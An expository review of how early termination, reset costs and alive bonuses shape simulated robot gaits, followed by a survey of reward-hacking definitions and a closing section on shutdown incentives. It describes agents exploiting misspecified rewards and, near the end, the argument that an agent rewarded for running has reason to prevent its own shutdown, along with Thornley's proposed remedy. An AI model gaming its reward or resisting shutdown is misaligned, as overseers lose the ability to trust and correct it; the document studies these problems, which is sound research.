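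The printed code shows that a reward term can have a sensible description and still not do what it describes. The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses two numbers from the robot's list of observations, but counting through that list shows that they are forces at two joints, not measurements from the feet. The code also sums the penalty over all the simulated robots and subtracts the same total from each one's reward, so no robot can gain by jumping less than the others. A working version might have done harm, since runners have both feet off the ground for part of every stride.

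Other parts of the code resemble what human designers write. All five of GPT-4's rewards end the episode when the torso tilts by more than about 41 degrees, so the final gait depends partly on that rule. The last reward also adds up to 2 points per step for an upright torso, which works as an alive bonus.

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students a video of the robot trained with the person's comments and a video of the best robot from the automatic loop. A large majority preferred the first robot, although it ran a little slower. Ma and colleagues also judged its gait safer and more stable. The test compared only one pair of policies, but it provides direct evidence about how the gait looked, which the task scores do not measure.

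Like the recordings in an adversarial prior, the person's comments supplied an idea of running that was in neither the task score nor GPT-4's first attempt. Ma and colleagues propose that a vision-language model, which accepts images or video as well as text, could write the comments from footage of the trained robot, but they did not test this. Before such a model could replace the person, someone would have to check that it detects a duck walk or a hop on one foot as reliably as people do.

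## Experiments on the ending rule itself, 2024 to 2026

Most researchers who removed the ending rule before 2024 also changed the reward, the starting states or the robot, so the effect of the rule was hard to isolate. Several later experiments varied the rule more directly. Their results depend partly on whether reward is measured per step or per episode, because a robot that keeps falling can earn more reward per step than one that stays up, but far less per episode.

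### Three versions of Hopper

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton asked whether an algorithm that learns to hop in one version of Hopper can also do so in another. They tested SAC, MBPO and ALM (a method that learns to predict a compressed description of the robot's state) on Gym's standard Hopper, the same Hopper without termination, and the DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper, and reported results over 30 random seeds.

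| | Gym Hopper | Gym Hopper without termination | DeepMind Control Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | solved the task | similar return | struggled |
| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggled | no reward |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | similar return | no reward |

MBPO's result conflicts with the early-termination dilemma of 2019, in which algorithms with a model of the physics tended to do worse with termination than without it.

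Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton included the middle version to test whether early termination explained most of the gap between the two standard tasks. It does not for SAC and ALM, which both worked without termination in Gym. The DeepMind Control Hopper also has an extra torso joint and a per-step reward between 0 and 1. A robot that has toppled earns nothing for the rest of its 1000 steps, so an untrained one rarely gets any reward to learn from.

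The algorithms kept the settings their inventors had chosen for Gym, and moderate tuning did not make MBPO or ALM perform well. TD-MPC2, a newer algorithm that also learns a model, does well on the DeepMind Control Hopper, so learning a model does not in itself prevent good performance.

### Equal returns and different gaits

SAC and ALM earned about as much without termination as with it, but that does not show that their Hoppers still hopped. Apart from the small control cost, Hopper's return is the number of healthy steps plus the sum of its speeds. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so the speeds add up to the distance in metres divided by 0.008. Under the current code, very different episodes can have the same return:

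| | Healthy steps | Distance in 8 seconds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop at 2 m/s throughout | 1000 | 16 m | 3000 |
| Hop at 2 m/s for 4 seconds, then roll at 3 m/s | 500 | 20 m | 3000 |
| Roll at 3 m/s throughout | 0 | 24 m | 3000 |

The number of healthy steps would tell these episodes apart. For SAC and ALM, Voelcker and colleagues report only the returns.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour, includes one from Batra and colleagues. They had built an algorithm that looks for as many different gaits as possible and sorts them by the share of time each foot touches the ground. They assumed that a walking robot could not reach a share of zero. Then they removed the rule that ended an episode when the humanoid dropped below a minimum height. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips,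 torso and hands in the air, with almost no contact from either foot.

The algorithm searched for varied behaviours, so ordinary training might not have converged on this gait. The case still shows that a humanoid can travel without walking, and that the height limit had hidden this way of moving.

Voelcker and colleagues looked at movement in one experiment, using a method called DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which has no task reward. The agent receives the number of a skill, a discriminator predicts that number from the robot's state, and the reward is higher when the prediction is better. With 20 skills, a perfect prediction adds log 20 (about 3) points more per step than a random one.

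"Diversity Is All You Need" tested DIAYN on Gym's Hopper with termination, and the robot learned a variety of dynamic movements. On the DeepMind Control Hopper, almost every skill that Voelcker and colleagues show consists of moving into a pose within 50 to 100 steps and staying there. A discriminator can easily recognise twenty distinct poses, so the agent gains nothing by learning anything harder. In Gym, most such poses would end the episode, and the agent would lose the reward for all later steps. The remaining upright poses look much alike, so differences in movement are probably more useful for telling skills apart.

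Voelcker and colleagues conclude that early termination is part of what makes DIAYN work as intended. That is plausible, but they ran DIAYN on the DeepMind Control Hopper, which also has an additional joint. Running it on the Gym Hopper without termination would have isolated the effect of early termination.

### A fixed price for falling

An experimenter can also keep the fall and the reset but count the rewards that come afterwards. The task then becomes a continuing task, and the simulator charges a reset cost c whenever it puts the robot back on its feet. With V for estimated value, the learning target for the step on which the robot falls changes as follows:

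- episodic task: r
- continuing task: r − c + γV(starting position)

In the continuing task, a fall costs only c plus whatever the robot loses by starting again from rest, which may be very little.

In the earlier example of the diving Hopper, with an alive bonus of 1, hopping earns 4 points per step, while diving earns 5 but ends in a fall after ten steps. Hopping is far better in the episodic task. In the continuing task, the robot can dive again after every reset, so diving averages 5 − c/10 points per step, where c is the reset penalty. Diving is then better than hopping unless the penalty is at least 10 points.

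Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, encountered this problem when they adapted SAC to continuing tasks. With Gym's original reward and no reset cost, in most runs their Hopper earned more reward per step than one trained in episodes. But its total reward between resets was below 1000, less than a Hopper would earn by standing still for 1000 steps. They explain that repeatedly diving, falling and starting again maximises the average reward.

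To fix this, they dropped the alive bonus and subtracted 500 points for each fall. Dropping the bonus changes little in a continuing task, since the robot receives it on nearly every step whatever it does. With the new reward, the continuing version of SAC did as well on Hopper as the episodic version, as measured by Gym's original return. The same fix worked with penalties of 100 for Walker2d and 50 for Ant and Humanoid.

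In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) compared four algorithms in the two kinds of task. They trained each for 3 million steps in ten runs, then tested all the policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing task. The table gives SAC's reward per step, with the number of resets in brackets.

| | Episodic training | Reset cost 1 | Reset cost 10 | Reset cost 100 |
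|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4.75 (1.1) | 7.61 (5.7) | 7.22 (2.6) | 6.67 (4.5) |
| Hopper | 3.96 (11.0) | 4.07 (50.2) | 4.20 (52.3) | 4.26 (35.4) |
| Humanoid | 6.16 (1.4) | 7.64 (215.3) | 8.01 (163.5) | 7.61 (2.2) |
| Walker2d | 5.01 (23.9) | 5.84 (76.4) | 5.79 (91.1) | 5.75 (197.8) |

The rewards in the columns for costs of 1 and 100 exclude reset costs. The rewards in the other two columns appear to include a cost of 10 per reset, which lowers them by at most 0.16.

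With a reset cost of 10, Humanoid fell about every 61 steps, or every 0.9 seconds, and earned 8.01 points per step. The version trained in episodes hardly ever fell and earned 6.16. Random actions earn about 4.6, largely from the alive bonus, so the robot that kept falling improved on random actions by roughly twice as much as the one trained in episodes. The other algorithms mostly show the same pattern, though PPO earned more on Ant and Walker2d when trained in episodes.

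Whether SAC's Hopper did well depends on the measure. At a reset cost of 10, it earned 4.20 points per step, above the 3.8 needed to meet Gym's threshold of 3800. But it fell about every 191 steps, so it collected around 800 points between falls. By that total, which is Gym's usual measure, it did worse than a Hopper that never moves, as did Farrahi and Mahmood's Hopper.

Farrahi and Mahmood call the reward behind this behaviour faulty, while Wan and colleagues suggest that learning when to fall can be better than always avoiding falls, provided the rewards after a reset really count. If somebody has to pick the robot up, the reset penalty ought to reflect that effort, and 10 points is probably too little.

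### Setting the price

On Humanoid, raising the reset cost from 1 to 100 cut SAC's resets from 215.3 to 2.2. The reward before costs barely changed, going from 7.64 to 7.61, although a higher reset cost should lower the reward the robot earns while moving as well as make falls rarer. A steady gait that earned just as much was already available at the lower cost, but that cost did little to favour it during training. TD3's reward before costs rose from 6.21 to 7.78.

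The same change lowered Ant's reward with DDPG (an older relative of TD3), TD3 and SAC, but raised it from 2.34 to 4.08 with PPO. Wan and colleagues conclude that the reset cost is partly a setting to tune for the algorithm, much like the alive bonus. The reset cost describes how bad a fall is and also affects whether the robot finds a good gait.

*RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) had already proposed a way to set the penalty for falling automatically. Its algorithm maximises the average reward per step, written ρ, instead of a discounted sum. Ordinary termination does not work with this objective, because the endless zeros after a fall would pull every average down to zero. An earlier average-reward method, ATRPO, therefore reset the robot after a fall and subtracted a fixed 100 points from the reward.

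Hisaki and Ono let the designer choose how often the robot may fall. If ρ_reset is the share of steps that end in a fall and ε the highest acceptable share, the problem is to maximise ρ while keeping ρ_reset at or below ε. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Improve the policy to increase ρ − λρ_reset, which is the average reward with a reset cost of λ.
2. Raise λ if the robot falls more often than ε allows, and lower it towards zero if the robot falls less often.

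The diving Hopper falls on one step in ten, so its ρ_reset is 0.1. If the designer allows one fall in 1000 steps, the penalty λ keeps rising until it passes 10, and hopping becomes the better choice. The designer doesn't need to know this threshold. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would raise it to 100, but the limit on falls would stay the same.

On Ant, Hisaki and Ono also tried fixed costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500. A cost of 10 worked best, and the others lowered performance. The full method matched or beat SAC with its best discount factor on five of six tasks, including Hopper, Ant and Humanoid. Part of this comes from the average-reward objective, since adding the automatic cost to ordinary SAC did not help as much on Ant.

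Adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but Wan and colleagues found that it can ruin learning. When they added 100 to every reward, SAC's gain over random actions shrank by 21 per cent on Hopper and disappeared on Humanoid. With γ = 0.99, the constant adds 10,000 to the value of every state, and the network has to detect differences that are much smaller than this. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward removed nearly all of the damage.

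*AGILE* (2026), a training system for humanoid robots, also sets the termination penalty automatically, basing it on the agent's own value estimates. When a Booster T1 learned to stand up, this penalty led to fewer failures than a hand-tuned one and to more consistent results across five runs. The same setting worked for all of the system's tasks.

### No resets, or resets on request

Wan and colleagues tested how useful resets are by removing them from five tasks, including a version of Ant whose legs could bend far enough to right it after a flip. None of the four algorithms learned to move this Ant reasonably well in most runs. They also failed with Swimmer and with a humanoid that had to stand up from the floor.

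Wan and colleagues then added random resets, with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.01 per step. These resets did not depend on falling, but they raised SAC's gain over random actions by 150 per cent on Ant and by 1384 per cent on Swimmer.

Wan and colleagues found two reasons why resets helped. The humanoid got stuck near the floor, and a random reset freed it without the agent having to discover a way up. Swimmer kept turning until the recorded angle of its front segment reached −50 radians, about eight full turns, and each new angle was an unfamiliar input to the network. When they converted the angles so that a full turn returned to the same number, DDPG, TD3 and SAC improved severalfold without any resets. Resets therefore help partly by keeping the robot in states similar to those the network has already trained on.

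Wan and colleagues left Hopper out of these tasks because they wanted only tasks in which a robot could recover from any mistake, and they say that a fallen Hopper "is unable to stand back up". The Hopper that Rajeswaran and colleagues used in 2017 did get up from the floor and hop away, but they had changed its physics and reward and removed termination, so it was not the standard Hopper of 2025.

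Farrahi and Mahmood describe their changes to the physics as giving robots less power, more mass or both, which should make it harder to get up. They do not list the values for Hopper, so it remains unproven that the standard body can stand up, but their result makes a purely physical obstacle unlikely. The standard reward offers much less help, since it credits a fallen robot for sliding forward but not for raising its torso partway. Farrahi and Mahmood also link the difficulty to the reward, writing that learning to stand up is much harder, "if not impossible", with the original rewards. The statement by Wan and colleagues is therefore best read as a claim about the standard task, not about one-legged robots in general.

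Wan and colleagues also let the agent decide when to reset. They removed the automatic resets and added one number to each action, the probability of requesting a reset. The robot could in principle recover from a stumble by itself and request a reset only when it was stuck, but many policies reset more often than with automatic resets and earned about the same reward. With DDPG, Hopper earned 4.09 points per step with 104 resets in 10,000 steps, compared with 4.10 points per step and 54 resets when resets were automatic.

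Performance on Humanoid was worse with all four algorithms. The DDPG policy requested a reset about every third step on average and earned 4.10 points per step, less than random actions earn with automatic resets. The agent had to learn which positions it could not recover from, whereas the automatic rule defines them from the start.

### A hundred bodies under three rules

All these studies use a few familiar robots, but *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (Qiu, Yang and Cygan, 2026) trained 100 different bodies that an evolutionary algorithm had designed in earlier work. Some had evolved for speed on flat ground, some for moving over uneven terrain and some for pushing a box across such terrain. In the new experiment, every body had to learn to walk forward on flat ground.

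Qiu and colleagues compared three ending rules under the same reward, which was forward speed minus a tiny control cost, with no alive bonus. The Standard rule ended an episode when the torso fell below 20 per cent of its starting height, and the Strict rule when it fell below 50 per cent. Reset-free episodes ended only at the time limit or an upper height limit. Gymnasium's limits correspond to about 27 per cent of starting height for Ant and between 56 and 71 per cent for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. They trained each body three times under each rule with PPO, 900 runs in all, and tested every policy with the Standard limit. Scores are average rewards per step, roughly the speed in metres per second.

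| Bodies evolved for | Standard | Strict | Reset-free | Average share of Standard score kept without fall resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.45 | 55% |
| Uneven terrain | 2.30 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 84% |
| Pushing a box | 2.65 | 2.32 | 2.09 | 72% |

The ending rule changed which bodies ranked highest. The rankings after Strict and Reset-free training had a correlation of only 0.21, whereas repeating the training with new random seeds would give about 0.89. Only ten bodies appeared in the top 20 under both rules.

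Qiu and colleagues suggest that bodies evolved on rough ground cope better after a stumble because their ancestors met such situations often. The results fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

A relative height limit was nearly as hard to choose as an absolute one. Each body's torso is a ball with a radius of 10 centimetres. For the 28 shortest bodies, the Standard limit is below 10 centimetres, so a torso resting on the floor never triggers it. Every robot starts slightly above the ground, and under the Strict limit the initial drop usually ended the episode within 0.4 seconds for 11 bodies, even after training. Leaving out either group barely changed the correlation, so these faults do not explain the main result.

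The scores give little information about gaits. For most bodies, the test stops once the torso drops below the Standard limit, so it would largely miss a fast roll along the floor. The rankings also changed when Qiu and colleagues tested without a height limit, but that score, too, measures speed rather than how a body moves.

The rule can distort comparisons between algorithms as well as between bodies. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a technique that rewrites an agent's stored experience as though the agent had been pursuing different priorities. On Hopper, the technique's harm had an effect size of 2.86 with termination and 0.51 without it. The technique also did great harm on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early, so termination made an existing problem look much larger on Hopper.

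Designers still use the ending rule to choose a gait. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) ends the episode when a simulated rat's trunk or upper limbs touch the ground or its body tilts more than 45 degrees, partly to "prevent prone or rolling behaviors". The rat also gets an alive bonus of 1 per step, which the paper says discourages early termination "without shaping behavior". In Hopper, however, a constant bonus of the same size can determine whether diving or standing earns more reward.

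*Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on endings even more explicitly. It trains a simulated Booster K1 humanoid to ride a skateboard without a recording to imitate, and ends episodes to prevent the robot from earning a high return without skating. The robot kept one foot on the board and the other off it about 97.6 per cent of the time, and moved the board at 0.27 metres per second. It kept its pushing foot low and moved it cautiously instead of swinging it back freely between pushes. The endings ruled out other ways of moving the board but did not teach the robot a natural skating style.

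## When a gait counts as reward hacking

Calling a gait degenerate assumes that the designer wanted a different one. Without the termination rule, Hopper could roll and Ant could wiggle as fast as they moved with their usual gaits. One view is that they solved the task as written, and the complaint is about taste or the benchmark's difficulty. The opposing view is that the researchers clearly intended a different gait, but the reward didn't specify it.

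### Did the rolling Hopper solve its task?

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. They write that this is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the agent found a new way to earn its reward. It is still a failure for someone who wants stacked blocks, and the fault lies in the reward rather than the algorithm.

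There is a good case that the rolling Hopper is not reward hacking. The reward is for speed and does not specify hopping, and rolling is a sensible way to travel. The designers of TARS3D worked hard to make a robot roll. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* objects that such movements are "not particularly meaningful or difficult to achieve", not that the robots fail at the task. A task that an agent can solve by tipping over is a poor test of algorithms, and changing the reward makes the test harder.

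But the purpose of that test also supports the other side, for a reason that doesn't depend on taste. Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel used Hopper to test whether an agent would give up a short-term gain to avoid a fall. If a fallen Hopper can roll at the target speed, it loses almost no reward by falling, and the experiment no longer tests foresight.

The intended behaviour was also documented before any of their Hoppers rolled. Gym's limits on height and lean had long ruled out rolling, and the new rewards were meant to restore the standard behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so removing those limits changed the specification, just as editing the reward would have.

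The intended gait is less well documented for Ant. Gym's lenient rule would have allowed most kinds of wiggling, so the only evidence is what researchers were used to seeing. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell welcome ones from unwelcome ones.

### Rewards that rank gaits differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards by the way they rank policies. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if the set of policies under consideration contains some π and π′ for which:

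J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. Usually one reward is the proxy and the other is the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Both inequalities are strict, so a switch that leaves either return unchanged does not count.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because the robot can never raise its proxy reward by making a choice that is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

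The same test works for Hopper. Suppose the proxy is 2 − |v − 2|, which rewards only closeness to a target speed of 2 metres per second. The table compares this proxy with two rewards the designer might have intended. One is the repaired reward of 2020, which adds the height penalty. The other gives 1 point for hopping at the target speed and nothing for any other behaviour. All figures are rewards per step.

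| | Proxy | Intention: repaired reward | Intention: only hopping counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop at 2 m/s | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Roll at 2 m/s | 2 | −9.25 | 0 |
| Stand still | 0 | −1.25 | 0 |

If the repaired reward is the intended one, it and the proxy form a hackable pair, but only because they rank rolling and standing in opposite orders. Rolling scores 2 points more than standing under the proxy and 8 points less under the repaired reward. The comparison between rolling and hopping, which prompted the original complaint, doesn't make the pair hackable, because rolling and hopping score equally under the proxy.

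If only hopping counts as the intended behaviour, the proxy and intended rewards are unhackable on these three policies. Hopping and rolling receive the same proxy reward, rolling and standing receive the same intended reward, and hopping scores higher than standing on both. However, an agent trained on the proxy still has no reason to prefer hopping to rolling.

Adding one more policy changes this verdict. A Hopper that hops for half its steps and stands for the other half earns 1 point per step under the proxy and 0.5 under the intention. Rolling earns 2 and 0, so the two rewards now rank these policies in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can freely randomise its actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often it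 visits each state and takes each action there. The result still holds when only policies that do well on the proxy are considered.

A useful unhackable proxy exists for a finite list of policies, provided their visit counts do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this corrected condition. The visit counts of any two policies lie on a line, for instance, and a proxy that distinguishes between the two can only repeat the true ranking or reverse it.

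Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Early termination limits the policies, and once rolling is impossible, hopping ranks above standing under the proxy and both intentions. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts disagreements that no training run would reach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical and repeats the warning.

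### Hacking relative to a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the behaviour that the designer had in mind, which they call the base policy. Their definition has two parts:

1. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

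In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive as people do. A policy trained to maximise average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely but the cars on the ramps never arrive.

For Hopper, whether rolling counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. The next table uses the same proxy and treats the repaired reward as the true reward, under which rolling at 2 metres per second earns −9.25 per step.

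| Base policy | Correlation of proxy and true reward | True reward of the base policy | Is rolling reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hops half the time, stands half the time | 1 | −0.25 | Yes |
| Slides on the floor, half the time at 1 m/s and half at 2 m/s | 1 | −9.75 | No |
| Stands half the time, rolls half the time | −1 | −5.25 | The proxy does not qualify |

Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the pair of rewards is hackable in all three rows, because the rewards have not changed. The definitions can also disagree when the pair is unhackable. If only hopping counts, the pair is unhackable on the original three policies, but the base policy in the first row earns 0.5 and rolling earns 0, so rolling is reward hacking under the other definition.

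Much of the dispute about Hopper can be restated as a disagreement over the base policy. Rolling looks like a loss compared with the standard gait, but a steady roll looks like progress compared with an untrained robot flailing on the floor. For the experiment by Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, the standard gait is the natural choice.

The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise a policy for visiting states more often than the base policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise:

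proxy return − λ√χ²

Here χ² is the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state-action pair to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's steps, minus 1. In theory, λ should be σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is the correlation.

Suppose the base policy rolls on 1 per cent of its steps and divides the rest equally between hopping and standing. The rolling steps lower the correlation from 1 to 0.67, so λ is about 0.74. A policy that only rolls does so 100 times as often as the base policy, so χ² is 99 and its score is 2 − 0.74 × √99 = −5.4. A policy that only hops gets the same proxy reward but a smaller penalty, so it scores 1.3.

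In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 thousand. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57.38 thousand, while adding the penalty raised it to −1.15 thousand. Penalising unusual actions instead of unusual states worked less well, and in two other simulations did not improve on the base policy. The choice between penalising actions and states would matter for Hopper, since one slightly different push can leave the robot on the floor for a long time. But the method depends on a decent base policy, and a designer who already has one that hops has solved much of the problem.

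### Do more capable agents exploit wrong rewards more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine misspecified rewards for four simulations. For each reward, they trained neural networks that varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and checked whether larger networks achieved less of the true reward.

| Simulation | What was wrong with the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change in behaviour? |
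|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 response | Health cost too small | No | No |
| COVID-19 response | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, a video game | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
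| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | No | No |
| Blood glucose control | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

When the reward was average speed, smaller networks merged the controlled car onto the motorway, but networks above a certain size stopped it on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition and warn that nobody could have predicted it by extending the earlier trend. In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even when hacking occurred.

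More capable agents therefore often, but not always, earned less true reward. In the version of Riverraid that penalised shooting, larger networks shot less, survived longer and scored more points. When a reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, enlarging the network did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did. The researchers designed the nine rewards to be wrong in particular ways, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

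The glucose simulation also shows that whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the stated intention. Pan and colleagues treat the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. Laidlaw and colleagues reverse these roles in the same simulator, so a policy that one paper counts as hacking could be a success in the other.

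Rolling does not fit the pattern well, because a weak agent may well learn to roll before it can hop. A HalfCheetah that learned to cartwheel fits better. Skalse and colleagues cite it as an example of better optimisation producing unexpected behaviour. The agent beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could spot a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50.

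### Curriculum gates, push tests and reference motions

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) argues that the reward is only one of several places where a number can indicate success when the intended behaviour is missing. The evidence comes from training a simulated 1.91-metre humanoid in four stages on a laptop.

The reward had familiar faults. One term rewarded the robot for matching a commanded speed, but its curve was so flat near the target that a robot told to stand still could drift at 0.2 metres per second and keep 85 per cent of that reward. As a result, the robot crept forward. Without a penalty on the waist joint, the waist stayed twisted at its 45-degree limit on every step. That policy had a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8 against 5.3 per cent).

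The next fault was in the curriculum, the schedule that makes a task harder as the robot improves. The robot was learning to lift one leg, and a gate raised the target height whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians, but the logged average was 0.06 to 0.07. If one joint in ten misses by that much for 30 per cent of the motion, it adds only 0.03 to the average. The gate therefore raised the target all seven times while the robot kept both feet on the ground. Checking for falls did not reveal the fault, because a robot is very stable when it keeps both feet down.

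Bora also found a fault in a balance test. All the simulated robots started together and were pushed after the same delay, so the push caught them at the same point in their stride. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88 per cent of them, while a push four times as strong knocked over only 50 per cent. Testing more robots would not have corrected the error, because they would all still have been pushed at the same point. When the pushes came at random times, falls while walking rose steadily from 3 per cent for the weakest push to 47 per cent for the strongest.

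Finally, the robot could not copy the reference leg-lift motion without toppling, because the motion placed its centre of mass 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot. Seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration all failed. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees in the reference motion almost removed the offset.

Only some of these faults resemble reward hacking. Training produced a policy that passed the faulty leg-lift gate, much as it produces one that exploits a faulty reward. The push test gave a wrong measurement, but no policy had learned to exploit it. Bora recognises this difference but argues that designers should check every number they rely on. The results come from one simulated robot and one training run, but the leg-lift gate still clearly illustrates the problem with using an average score for Hopper, since neither number shows whether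 a foot left the ground.

### A length penalty without a task

Language models also learn when to stop. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, trained models to reason in writing before choosing an answer, with a limit of 4096 tokens (words or pieces of words). One model, with nine billion parameters, finished its reasoning within the limit only 45.9 per cent of the time, often because it repeated itself. The reward for a piece of reasoning was:

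improvement in the answer's probabilities − 0.0001 × (tokens beyond a budget)

With a budget of 3072 tokens, reasoning that ran to the limit lost about 0.1 points. After training, the model finished 93.9 per cent of the time, and the average length fell from 2494 to 868 tokens.

In a separate comparison on an earlier version of a model, Zhuang and colleagues replaced the first part of the reward with random noise. The model still learned to finish almost every time. Without the length penalty, it wrote more and finished less often. The training method compares several attempts at the same question, and noise doesn't give any kind of attempt a higher reward on average, so the penalty was probably the only consistent signal. The quality of the probabilities, however, depended on the real reward.

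The closest parallel in locomotion is the Hopper that scored around 1000 points with a reward from an untrained discriminator, which also contained no information about the task. In both experiments, the length-dependent part of the reward produced behaviour that could pass for success.

The resemblance is limited because a Hopper ends its episode by failing, whereas a language model that stops has usually finished its work. The language model's penalty was also explicit and applied only beyond the budget, while Hopper learns to prolong episodes because falling forfeits later reward. Stopping early can still make a language model less accurate. For a four-billion-parameter model, a budget of 512 tokens lowered accuracy on pairs of hard questions from 60.4 to 52.9 per cent, with the greatest loss on problems that needed long calculations.

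### Agents without a preference about length

An agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to keep running. Researchers who worry about advanced AI resisting shutdown often model shutdown as an absorbing state, just as Gym's theory models a fall. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the argument that such a state closes off all other options, so only a very particular reward would lead an agent to choose it. A simple example from locomotion is a reward under which Hopper loses 3 points on every step, so it does best to dive and end the episode.

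*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent would have preferences about what it achieves before shutdown but not about when shutdown happens, so it should never spend resources to delay shutdown. In the paper, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

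They tested the idea in small grid worlds with coins and a button that postpones the end of the episode. In their main example, the episode lasts four moves, or eight if the agent presses the button, and the longer episode gives access to a more valuable coin. The agent plays a series of episodes and cannot observe how long the earlier ones lasted. Its reward for a coin of value c is:

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

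In this formula, i is the number of the current episode in the series, N is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most an agent can collect in an episode of that length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short episode worth as much as a perfect long one. The other factor, with λ = 0.9, discourages repetition. After two long episodes, it is 0.9 for a third long one and 1.11 for a short one. The best policy is therefore to choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible.

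Agents trained on an ordinary coin reward pressed the button almost every time. After roughly the same amount of training, agents given the new reward pressed it about half the time and collected the best coin available whether or not they pressed it. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since used the same idea to train agents with deep reinforcement learning and got near-optimal results in grid worlds, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

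An agent's choice when pressing a button has no penalty doesn't show whether it would give something up for a longer life. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random would be foolish to give anything up to change the odds, but they describe this step as somewhat speculative and did not test it. Their agents were also far simpler than the ones the proposal is meant for.

The proposal removes the incentive that keeps Hopper upright. In the earlier example with an alive bonus of 1, hopping forever returns 400 and a ten-step dive returns 47.8. If 47.8 is the highest possible return in ten steps, dividing each return by the best for its length gives 1 in both cases, so the robot loses nothing by diving. That would be a poor way to train a walking robot, which should avoid falling. But people may want to shut an agent down, and an agent that treats shutdown as Hopper treats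 a fall would have a reason to prevent it.
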